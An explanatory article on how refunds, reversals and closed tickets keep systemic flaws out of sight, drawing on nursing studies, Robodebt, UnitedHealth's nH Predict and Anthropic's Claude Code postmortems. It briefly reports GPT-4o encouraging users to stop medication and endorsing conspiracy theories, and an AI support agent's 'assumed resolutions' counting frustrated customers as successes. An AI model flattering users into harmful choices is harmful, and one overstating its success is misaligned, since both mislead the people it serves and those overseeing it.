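# How resolving individual complaints can hide systemic flaws in deployed AI

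## What is a systemic flaw in a deployed AI system, and what path does a complaint take?

A systemic flaw in a deployed AI system is a defect that causes the same kind of failure for many people. A system is deployed when people already use it or are affected by its decisions, such as a chatbot that answers a shop's customers, a program that ranks job applicants, or an app that assigns delivery work. When someone complains about a failure, the organisation running the system usually corrects that one case, for example with a refund or a reversed decision. This helps the person who complained but doesn't fix the cause. Once the case is closed, the organisation often overlooks the sign that other people may have had the same problem.

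A single failure is weak evidence of a systemic flaw, because chatbots vary their answers and users sometimes object to correct output. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that one bad experience need not mean anything is wrong with the system as a whole, but a growing number of similar ones may. The person affected has little basis for telling the difference. A mortgage applicant turned down by a bank's software sees one refusal. A tendency to refuse some groups more often than others would show only across thousands of applications, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) argues that the applicant may have no way of knowing about it.

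Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "flaw" more broadly in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared reporting form. They apply it to any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if no one has yet been harmed. They use "incident" only for a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. By these definitions, one flaw can lead to thousands of incidents, or may not yet have led to any.

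### Where a flaw can lie

The defect may be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting conversations in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, as Dai and colleagues recount. Correcting one conversation would not have prevented the same behavior in others, because they all ran on the same model.

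A flaw may also be in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before every conversation. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling it to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between actions to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

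The same account describes a defect in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed. In March the company shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things and make odd choices.

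The serving infrastructure, which sits below the software, consists of the machines and routing that carry each request to a copy of the model. Three bugs at this level degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in the worst hour.

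Finally, the defect can be in the business process around the system. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms that people describe on social media, quotes a gig worker who accepted an order at 2.45pm. The app gave a pick-up time of 2.43pm and then marked down the worker's punctuality record. A clock error in the software might explain the impossible time, but the penalty suggests a rule that counts lateness without checking whether the worker could have been on time.

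Symptoms rarely show which of these places to look in. Besides the bug and the prompt line, Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. The three changes affected different users on different dates, and together they looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic also believes that the bug behind the forgetfulness made users' allowances run out faster than expected, which would mean that one cause produced two seemingly unrelated complaints.

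### From harm to closed case

A failure goes through several steps before it becomes a closed case: someone suffers the harm, notices it, blames the system and reports it, then the report becomes a ticket, the person gets a remedy and the case drops off the list of open cases. People or facts go missing at each step. Sociologists of law have studied a similar path from injury to legal dispute, which they describe as "naming, blaming, and claiming". Fitzgerald and Dickins, in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, warn that even a well-designed survey of grievances misses the injuries that the injured never perceived.

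People often have to check an AI system's output to notice its mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about their habits, 24% said they rarely or never checked AI output, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checks prompted by suspicion catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones, so the failures people notice are not a representative sample of those that occur. Some people affected by an AI system, such as rejected job applicants, may have no output to check.

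A user who notices a bad result must then attribute it to the system rather than to their own mistake. Operators can influence that judgement. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant described a lead developer who responded to problem reports by suggesting that the user must have said something to trigger the behaviour. That will sometimes be true, since chatbots do pick up on what people type, but a user who wrongly accepts it will see no reason to complain. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints that spring. Anthropic said it had been investigating since early March and could not at first reproduce the problem, which from the outside would have been hard to tell from denial.

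Users never report most of what annoys them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Automated analysis of what they typed found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns. Annoyance does not prove an error, and some of those messages were ordinary requests for a correction, but negative sentiment was more than ten times as common as clicks of either kind.

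Consumer surveys can give very different figures. Retail TouchPoints reported that in a 2017 survey of American consumers, 76% of those with a problem had complained to the company about their most serious one. Both figures can be right, because a poor paragraph from a chatbot gives people less reason to complain than their worst purchase of the year. An AI company therefore can't borrow a standard reporting rate (the share of affected people who report a failure) from elsewhere. Complaints may also go unanswered, as 43% of those made on social media did in CCMC's *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025).

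When a complaint reaches a support desk, it becomes a ticket, and the design of the form determines which details are kept. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model (for instance, through a website or another company's product). Most of the 12 reporting systems in their survey had a structured field only for the model's name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found a comparable gap in existing collections of incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that take actions through other software. These collections lacked activity logs, system details and information about the tools the agents were using.

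A developer holds much of this information but may not be free to look at it. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the company's explanation that privacy controls kept its engineers from examining the faulty conversations unless users had reported them. This restriction protects users, but it also makes each report more valuable, because engineers may be unable to examine a conversation that nobody reports.

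Once complainants receive a remedy, they usually have no reason to keep pressing. But a company can provide a remedy and still repair the flaw. After Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, it first responded to complaints by making the setting easier to find, so that each user could raise it again. Most users left it alone, and on 7 April the company changed the default back for everyone. Later that month, after dealing with all three causes, it reset usage limits for every subscriber, including those who had never complained.

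It is hard to establish how often repair accompanies remedy. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) classified the responses to 1,060 AI incidents in a public repository and found some form of remedy in 15% and reform in 28%. But the repository draws mainly on news coverage, which leaves out the routine refunds that support agents grant. The figures are therefore weak evidence against the worry that organisations compensate people instead of changing anything.

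A complaint can be closed without being remedied. The software company Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers on behalf of other businesses, and charges $0.99 for each "resolution". Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. The second case, an "assumed resolution", includes customers who leave in frustration. Fin does pass the conversation to a human, without charge, when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation. *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on the company's user forum, raises a case these safeguards miss. A customer who gives up on the chat and sends an email three days later may appear in the records as one success and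 one unrelated enquiry.

### Incidents and problems

People who run computer services have separate names for getting a user working again and for finding out what went wrong. The names come from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on IT service management. EasyVista's *Incident Management* quotes its definitions. Incident management limits the damage by "restoring normal service operation as quickly as possible". A problem is "a cause, or potential cause, of one or more incidents", and problem management tries to make those incidents rarer or less harmful. If a mail server crashes every Monday, restarting it is incident management and finding out what happens on Mondays is problem management. (An "incident" in this sense is an interruption to a service. In writing on AI safety the word usually means an event that did harm.)

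Refunds, reversed decisions and corrected answers all belong to incident management. AWS's *Incident*, a glossary entry from Amazon's cloud business, calls incidents "problems" if they recur or if nobody can currently resolve them. A refund resolves the customer's case, so it can only become a problem if it recurs and somebody notices. EasyVista notes that staff typically identify problems by analysing incident records, but those records have lost people and details at every earlier step.

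An organisation that finds the cause of a problem does not have to fix it. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* defines a "known error" as a problem with a documented root cause and a workaround, and an organisation may reasonably leave one in place if repair would cost more than the failures do. Others remain through neglect, and Atlassian, which sells software for tracking such work, warns that the backlog of problems is where issues "go to die in some teams".

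The word "resolved" can mean different things. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the infrastructure bugs, Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had identified the root causes and put mitigations in place. It marked the incident resolved five days later, when it published a technical explanation. At a support desk, "resolved" may mean that the customer got a refund or simply stopped replying.

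### An invented example

Suppose a travel company lets customers change their bookings through an AI assistant, and 100,000 people use it once each in a month. A flaw in the surrounding software charges 1,000 of them a small fee for insurance they had declined. Of those 1,000 people, 400 notice the fee and 40 complain. The complaints go to 20 support agents, two to each, and the agents refund all 40 customers.

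| Customers who paid the fee | Number | What the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Never noticed | 600 | A booking record that looks normal |
| Noticed and did not complain | 360 | A booking record that looks normal |
| Complained | 40 | A booking record and a closed ticket |

The manager's dashboard accurately shows 100% of complaints resolved, because all 40 complaints led to refunds. But 1,000 people paid the fee, so only 4% of them got their money back. The flaw remains, so the next 100,000 bookings will produce about 1,000 more wrong charges.

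The agents acted reasonably. The 40 customers were better off with a quick refund than with a month's wait for an investigation, and two odd fees seem minor among an agent's other cases. The agents practised what researchers call first-order problem solving, getting past the immediate problem without acting on its cause. A colleague who read all 40 tickets together would have seen the same fee 40 times, though how many matching reports it takes to establish a pattern is a statistical question. The tickets alone would still not reveal the other 960 affected customers. To get from 40 to 1,000, the company would have to know that one affected customer in 25 complains, and it can't learn that from the complaints.

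A remedy can destroy the evidence of a flaw or merely leave it unused. The travel company has only left its evidence unused. The tickets and booking records still exist, and a search for customers who declined insurance but paid for it would find everyone affected. If the refund tool instead overwrote the booking, the fee would vanish from the record and the ticket would say only "goodwill payment". The customer would receive the same money, but an engineer who later looked for the fault would find 40 bookings with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

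## Why do people fix the case in front of them and leave the cause?

The support agents in the travel example refunded the fee and moved on to the next ticket. The closest study of this habit, *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses.

They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were what they called problems: something a nurse needed was missing, or something was in the way. (ITIL uses "problem" for the cause of an obstacle, but here it means the obstacle itself.) The other 28 were errors, tasks that someone did wrongly or needlessly even though the information to avoid this already existed. In one case, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy that the specialist cancelled after reviewing her case. Problems made up such a large share partly because the observers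 followed nurses, who can see that a drug is missing but can't see their own mistakes while making them.

One night a nurse on a cancer ward ran out of clean linen. She walked to another unit and took some, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. It took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, whereas nurses at other hospitals said they often had such supplies delivered by taxi. Her patients got clean beds, but the people who stocked the ward didn't learn that it had run out, and the other unit was now several sets short.

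Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. In second-order problem solving, the worker gets past the obstacle and also acts on its cause or tells someone who can. Tucker told ISRN, a research network, that the terms grew out of Argyris and Schön's distinction between single-loop learning, which corrects an error, and double-loop learning, which also questions the assumptions behind it.

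The researchers counted a response as second-order behaviour even if it only drew someone's attention to the situation, yet just 7% of the nurses' responses qualified. One came from a nurse whose colleague in intensive care had transferred a sleeping two-year-old and left him on a specialised bed that the unit needed back. As well as returning the bed, she rang the unit's manager to explain what had happened, and began by saying she didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

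For the other 93% of problems, the nurses followed an unspoken rule of doing only what was needed to keep caring for the patient. A second rule was to ask for help from people they were close to, even if someone else was better placed to correct the problem. They followed this rule for 42% of problems and broke it for only 7%. Asking a friend on the next ward protects a nurse's reputation for coping and avoids a bad-tempered doctor, but the friend can't change how linen is delivered.

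Coping with failures the hospital could have removed took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002), a profile of Tucker, gives the figure as 42 minutes a day.

These percentages don't describe hospitals in general, because the sample was small and the researchers chose eight of the nine hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. The ninth, with 47 beds, accounted for 34% of the observation time. Observers may also have missed cases where nurses raised a problem days later at a staff meeting. Because most of the hospitals were known for excellent nursing, poor nursing is less likely to explain the pattern. None of the work involved AI, but Tucker and Edmondson thought that computer help-desk operators and some customer service staff worked under similar conditions.

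### Why capable staff make it worse

The nurses worked hard. Nine in ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by an average of 45 minutes. Most of the obstacles they met were simple, such as a missing drug or an ordinary meal sent to a diabetic patient. Tucker and Edmondson blame the failure to fix causes on three things that hospitals value. Hospitals teach nurses to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong, so each nurse deals with her own shortages. To save money, they staff wards so tightly that nurses have no spare time. They also "empower" nurses by withdrawing managers from daily work, which removes the people with enough standing to resolve a problem with another department.

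Because the nurse was resourceful enough to find linen herself, she didn't have to report that it was missing, and nobody else learned of the shortage. She was pleased with her work, as were seven of the nine nurses who discussed how it felt to get round an obstacle. Of those interviewed, 70% believed that their manager expected them to cope alone, and they risked looking incompetent if they asked for help. One nurse recalled that colleagues used to offer ideas, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

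Reporting also takes nurses' time away from patients. According to the Harvard Gazette, a nurse's average task lasted two minutes, while documenting a problem and helping to address its cause could take seven. Tucker said even a two-minute phone call was a deliberate sacrifice that a nurse would feel at the end of the shift.

When staff do look for a cause, they often guess wrong. Tucker, Heisler and Janisse (2013), in *Organizational Factors that Contribute to Operational Failures in Hospitals*, traced 120 failures at two hospitals by following both the nurses and the departments that supplied them. Employees thought their own department was doing well and blamed badly trained people elsewhere, but errors and poor training accounted for only 14% of the failures. Cramped workspace caused 29%, badly designed processes 23%, and poor coordination between supply departments another 23%. Nine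 departments help get a drug to a patient, and a nurse who can't find it usually knows only that it's missing. A support agent looking at an odd fee is in much the same position, so the agent's report is good evidence that something failed but much weaker evidence of why.

### Making workarounds harder

People might be more likely to speak up about a problem when it is harder to work around. Tucker (2016), in *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures*, tested this in a laboratory with nurses who had to give medication to simulated patients. The nurses didn't know that two of the supplies they needed were missing. Tucker randomly placed half of them near a satellite pharmacy that stocked the missing items and half far from it. Both groups also had unsuitable supplies within reach, but using them broke hospital policy.

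*When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?* (Tucker, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 137 nurses. In one set of conditions, they had to inject 8 units of insulin, but the syringes at their workstation weren't correctly calibrated for it. They could walk to a distant store for the right syringe or convert the dose themselves. About a quarter (26%) used the wrong syringe, and eight of the 137 nurses miscalculated and gave 80 units, ten times the correct dose. Nurses far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement, but less likely to work around the shortage in a way that policy allowed.

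In a second experiment, Tucker varied both the distance and the nurses' access to the process owner, the person responsible for the process that had failed. Among nurses for whom the workaround was difficult, those with good access used permitted workarounds more often than those with poor access. Making the workaround difficult prompted nurses to offer ideas, but it was safer when they could easily reach someone able to help. A company that only took away its support agents' power to give refunds might hear more about the cause of the complaints, but its agents might also record the same payments under another name. The experiments measured whether nurses offered ideas and don't show that a hospital would act on them.

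Making workarounds harder does not seem to be the only way to get suggestions. *Work Design Drivers of Organizational Learning about Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2014), a seminar abstract on related experiments, reports that teaching nurses to see operational failures as waste prompted suggestions even when nothing blocked the workaround.

People can also talk about a problem often without helping to remove it. The blog post *Anita Tucker nurse study #2* (2013) summarises a pilot test from one of Tucker's earlier working papers, in which 92% of nurses spoke up about the problems they met. Only about a third of those who spoke up were trying to improve the process. The others wanted their own difficulty solved or were explaining why they hadn't finished a task. Support agents and their supervisors could likewise exchange messages regularly, nearly all of them about single customers.

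### How fixes crowd out prevention

Nurses had little time to pursue causes partly because they spent so much of it on workarounds. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a similar loop in manufacturing and other industries, based on more than a dozen case studies.

In their model, output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, which is roughly its output per hour. Capability declines without upkeep. When output falls short of the target, managers can ask for more hours, which raises output at once but only while the extra hours last. They can instead improve the process, which raises the output of every later hour but takes months for a simple process and sometimes years for a complex one.

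People eventually run out of spare hours, and then the extra work takes time from improvement. Capability falls, output drops further below the target, and managers ask for even more work. The loop is hard to notice because the decline comes late. A supervisor who postpones maintenance gets more output this month and breakdowns later. The loop can also run in the other direction, because a better process frees time for further improvement.

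Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the travel company's support desk has 100 staff hours a month and each ticket takes 15 minutes. An ordinary month brings 360 tickets, which take 90 hours and leave 10 for investigating causes. The insurance flaw adds 40 tickets, which use up those 10 hours. Tracing the flaw and getting it repaired would take 20 hours of the desk's time, so 80 customers would wait longer for an answer. After the repair, the desk would recover those 20 hours in two months. If the manager puts it off and a second flaw brings another 40 tickets a month, the desk falls 10 hours further behind every month, which makes the investigation more valuable but also harder to justify.

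Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, call this a capability trap. They add that managers who see poor results tend to blame the workers. If a manager then pressures the workers and output rises for a while, the manager may conclude that they had been slacking, although the gain came from skipped maintenance. *Superstitious Learning*, in The Systems Thinker, explains that companies also reward the people who solve crises and overlook those who prevent them.

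The model is a theory built from cases and simulations, and it doesn't predict how fast a particular organisation's processes will decline. Organisations can also escape the trap. At the American carmaker in the 2002 paper, one division cut its average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. A later effort to improve product development under the same executive largely failed.

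### Support targets and AI agents

Tucker's hotel key once opened a room that was already occupied. According to the Harvard Gazette, the clerk readily replaced the key, but Tucker insisted on knowing how the mix-up had happened and what would prevent another. A clerk with a queue and a target for serving guests quickly would have had good reason to replace the key without looking into the cause.

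Support desks commonly track average handling time (the minutes spent on each case), resolution rate (the share of cases closed as solved) and deflection (the share of enquiries dealt with before they reach a human agent). An agent who spends ten minutes describing the insurance fee to an engineer increases their average handling time without improving the other two measures.

Repairing the flaw can also make the figures look worse. Suppose the travel company's desk resolves 340 of its 400 monthly tickets, or 85%, including all 40 about the fee. After a repair, those 40 easy tickets disappear, and the desk resolves 300 of 360, or 83%. Average handling time also rises if the refunds were quicker than most cases, and deflection, the share of tickets handled without staff, falls if an AI agent had been dealing with them alone. Customers are better off, but this improvement would appear only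 in a measure such as complaints per thousand bookings, which would drop from 4.0 to 3.6.

Payment by results can have a similar effect, because a vendor paid for each resolved conversation has fewer to charge for once a flaw is repaired. At Intercom's price of $0.99 per resolution, an AI agent that settled the 40 complaints would earn its vendor $39.60 a month for as long as the flaw lasted. That sum is trivial, and a vendor that helped clients find their flaws might keep those clients longer.

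An AI support agent with permission to issue refunds makes the workaround about as easy as it can be. In Tucker's experiment, nurses with the easier workaround offered fewer ideas. The comparison is limited, because many of the nurses' reasons for silence don't apply to software. An AI agent doesn't have to finish a shift or impress a manager. It can attach the same structured note to every refund with almost no time or effort, while a nurse would have had to take several minutes away from patient care.

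Much therefore depends on how the company sets up the agent. If one AI system handles all 40 complaints, a single log can hold them all, which is better than having them scattered among 20 people. But the system may treat each conversation separately, with no access to the other 39 unless the company provides it. When people handled the complaints, 20 employees had at least seen the fee, and any of them might have mentioned it to a colleague. With the AI agent in their place, it's possible that nobody at the company has seen it.

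### The case for the quick fix

A patient who needs clean sheets tonight can't wait for the hospital to reform its linen supply, and a customer with a wrong charge wants the money back. Customers may care about more than speed. *Understanding Frontline Problem-solving Dynamics Using Video Recordings of Service Failure Interactions* (Singh, Marinova and Singh, 2016) found that customers value an employee's work on their problem whatever the outcome, and that empathy can be unhelpful.

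Tucker and Edmondson accept the need for a quick fix and include it in their definition of second-order problem solving, but they object to stopping there. Their ideal employee is a "noisy complainer", who gets the linen and then tells the manager and the supply department that the system failed.

Later evidence supports some tolerance of workarounds. Tucker and colleagues compared a survey of more than 4,000 nurses with records of pressure injuries (bedsores) among nearly 22,000 patients in 56 hospitals, and found no significant overall link between workarounds and injuries. On wards where supplies and equipment rarely failed, more workarounds were associated with more injuries, perhaps because nurses there were cutting corners when they didn't need to work around anything. On wards with frequent failures, the result was inconclusive, and workarounds may even have helped. The study was observational,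 so it can't show that workarounds caused or prevented injuries, and it didn't test whether reporting the failures would have prevented them.

The cause may also not be worth pursuing. Tucker and Edmondson estimated that workarounds cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year in nursing time, but that figure doesn't subtract the cost of preventing the failures. In Tucker and colleagues' study of two hospitals, the failures came from many causes, with no single large one to remove. Each failure takes about three minutes to work around. A nurse who spends seven minutes documenting one gets the time back only if the report prevents at least three repeats, and those repeats might have happened on someone else's shift. A support agent who writes up the insurance fee is in the same position. Each of the 20 agents gets two complaints, so most of the time saved will be other people's.

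## How do refunds, settlements and successful appeals keep a flaw out of sight?

An organisation that already suspects a flaw can deliberately hide it with the same remedies that the nurses and support agents used with no wish to hide anything. If it concedes to each person who fights hard enough, no court rules on the system, and the organisation can carry on as before with everyone else. Australia's government did much the same with Robodebt, a debt-collection programme that ran from 2015 to 2019.

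Robodebt applied a fixed rule to tax records and did not use machine learning. Anyone could have checked the rule by hand, so an opaque model can't be the reason the scheme lasted so long.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian law sets many welfare payments by what the recipient earned each fortnight. Recipients declared those earnings themselves, while the tax office held only a total from the employer, often for a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the two and asked recipients to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the total, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as their income for each one. This account comes from *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of a public inquiry into the scheme.

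Suppose, with invented figures, that a student receives a benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then leaves it for a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. Recipients may earn $300 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and they lose 50 cents for each dollar above that. The student declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. For each fortnight on the benefit, the system therefore calculates $700 of income above the limit and an overpayment of $350. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt is $4,550. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which brings the student's bill to $5,005.

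The average would have been right if the student had earned $1,000 every fortnight. The rule goes wrong for people with irregular work, which many welfare recipients have.

Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and they had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. Its own pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so it could expect to raise most debts by default. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people.

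Over the life of the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and collected about A$751 million of it (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*).

### Rulings that nobody outside could read

A recipient who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed each decision afresh. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes its two tiers. First-tier hearings were private, with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. Kyrou, a judge, says the reasons were privacy and history. The privacy concern is serious because a welfare file can hold details of someone's health, family and money. At the second tier, the department had to appear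 and the tribunal usually published the result.

First-tier decisions were private, while second-tier rulings were public. Either side could appeal to the second tier, but a recipient who had won had no reason to, and the department never appealed the decisions against averaging.

Kyrou, citing the commission's report, counts 431 of these decisions between 2016 and 2022. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, told Parliament there were 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The figure of 431 is better supported. The commission corrected its report four days after publishing it, and Kyrou spoke months after the correction and gives page numbers. The Canberra Times also took 431 from the report. In about 114 other decisions, tribunal members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. The commissioner found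 that those decisions had not considered the law that might make averaging unlawful.

The best known of the rulings against the department came in March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. Carney put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and it sent written submissions that did not answer two of the questions. Carney then ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The department's lawyers found no grounds to appeal the March ruling. The department did not mention the ruling to tribunal members in later cases, though Kyrou thinks its duties as a litigant required it to. It kept averaging, on the basis that some members still accepted the method.

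The commission found that the department generally followed the tribunal's directions in each case, by getting other evidence of the person's income, but otherwise ignored the rulings. At least once, an official put the reason for not appealing in writing, warning in a May 2018 recommendation that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

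Some of the silence looks more like inattention. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the key 2017 ruling. The law required the secretary of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to take account of tribunal decisions, but nobody passed them on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes a passage from the commission's report saying that neither department had any system for reviewing the rulings together.

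The 431 rulings amount to about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. Even if the department had corrected all of those cases within a day, 99.9% of the people affected would have noticed no difference. Few of them were in a position to appeal, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

Officials also handled other warnings case by case. Several people with alleged debts died by suicide. According to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, these deaths may have led to internal reviews of the individual cases, but neither department reviewed the scheme. According to the same summary, when the ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials first withheld a 2014 legal opinion against averaging and then supplied it with a false explanation. This concealment makes Robodebt weak evidence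 of how organisations usually behave, though it is much better evidence of how long a flaw can survive while the people who challenge it keep winning.

### Ending a case to avoid a ruling

In 2019 two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department chose to recalculate the debt from other evidence and hope the case would end, rather than defend the method and get a ruling on it. The new debt was nil, which was the right result for the applicant but left the court with no debt to rule on.

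This gained the department only a few months. On the same lawyers' suggestion, it asked the Solicitor-General for an opinion, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not support a debt without evidence of a steady income. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, but this settlement came with a public declaration by the court that averaged data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaging alone. In May 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, including those of people who had never complained. *Masterton* and *Amato* both ended without a trial, but *Amato* produced a statement about the method that other recipients could use.

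A group of recipients had also begun a class action, which the government settled in 2021 for $112 million. A judge, Bernard Murphy, approved it in open court but had doubts about its fairness because almost a third of the group would receive no money. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* recounts that Murphy also saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known averaging was unreliable. The royal commission later found a good deal of such evidence.

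On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved a new settlement of $475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier payments and refunds. It includes a claim for misfeasance in public office, which is roughly the knowing or reckless abuse of official power, and it covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative in the group died. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028. Without a public inquiry after the 2021 settlement, the question of what officials knew would probably not have been reopened.

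### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, identify first-tier tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and send them to senior officers. It said the Department of Social Services should bring all significant tribunal decisions to its secretary, and the body that replaced the tribunal should publish first-instance social security decisions that reach significant conclusions of law or affect policy. It also recommended reviving the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in 2015. The government accepted all of these recommendations in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

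The new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024. As Kyrou explains, it must publish any decision its president considers legally significant, and the president must inform ministers of systemic issues in its caseload. It can order a department to attend a hearing and send an important case to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account in similar cases.

Kyrou believes these powers would have brought Robodebt to the tribunal's attention by March 2017, but concedes that a department could still settle with the applicant before the senior panel ruled. If that happened, the president could alert ministers and ask the revived council to investigate, which it could do even though the applicant had accepted the settlement.

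Publication doesn't guarantee that an agency will learn anything. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024 and found that they could make better use of their tribunal results, particularly in settled cases. Its report recommends that senior executives receive quarterly figures on how often the tribunal overturns decisions and how often the agency settles. While that report was awaiting publication, the Department of Social Services announced that it would keep to its own reading of the law on a related method, income apportionment, despite a tribunal ruling of August 2024 that cast doubt on it. Unlike Carney's first ruling on Robodebt, this one was public. The welfare recipient appealed, and Thawley, Hespe and Kennett (2025) gave judgment in the Full Federal Court less than 11 months after the tribunal's ruling. The court declaration on Robodebt came 32 months after Carney's.

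### What a 90% reversal rate can and can't show

The scale of Robodebt is known because the government eventually went back through its records. With a private insurer, outsiders may have only the results of appeals. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had been covered by Medicare Advantage, a government-funded program run through private insurers, mostly for people over 65. A UnitedHealth subsidiary's program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They also allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that the company counted on so few people appealing. UnitedHealth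 disputes the claims and says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions.

In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing. A patient who had to appeal first and won would have little left to sue over. The ruling does not establish that nH Predict made mistakes, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

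At the alleged rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials (0.2%) and win 180 of those appeals (90%). The other 99,800 denials would go unappealed. If one in five of those was also wrong, 19,960 errors would remain, and appeals would have corrected fewer than one in 100 wrong denials.

The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and the reversal rate can't confirm it. The table below shows the results under other assumptions, counting every reversed denial as wrong and the 20 denials upheld on appeal as correct.

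| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing | Error rate across all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.18% |
| One in five | 19,960 | 20.1% |
| Half | 49,900 | 50.1% |
| Nine in ten | 89,820 | 90.0% |

All four rows are consistent with a 90% reversal rate. The reversal rate would equal the overall error rate if the people who appealed were a random sample of those refused, but people choose whether to appeal. Someone with a supportive doctor and strong evidence has more reason to appeal than someone with a doubtful claim, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. For some groups it could instead be lower, since the sickest patients may have the best claims and the least energy to pursue them.

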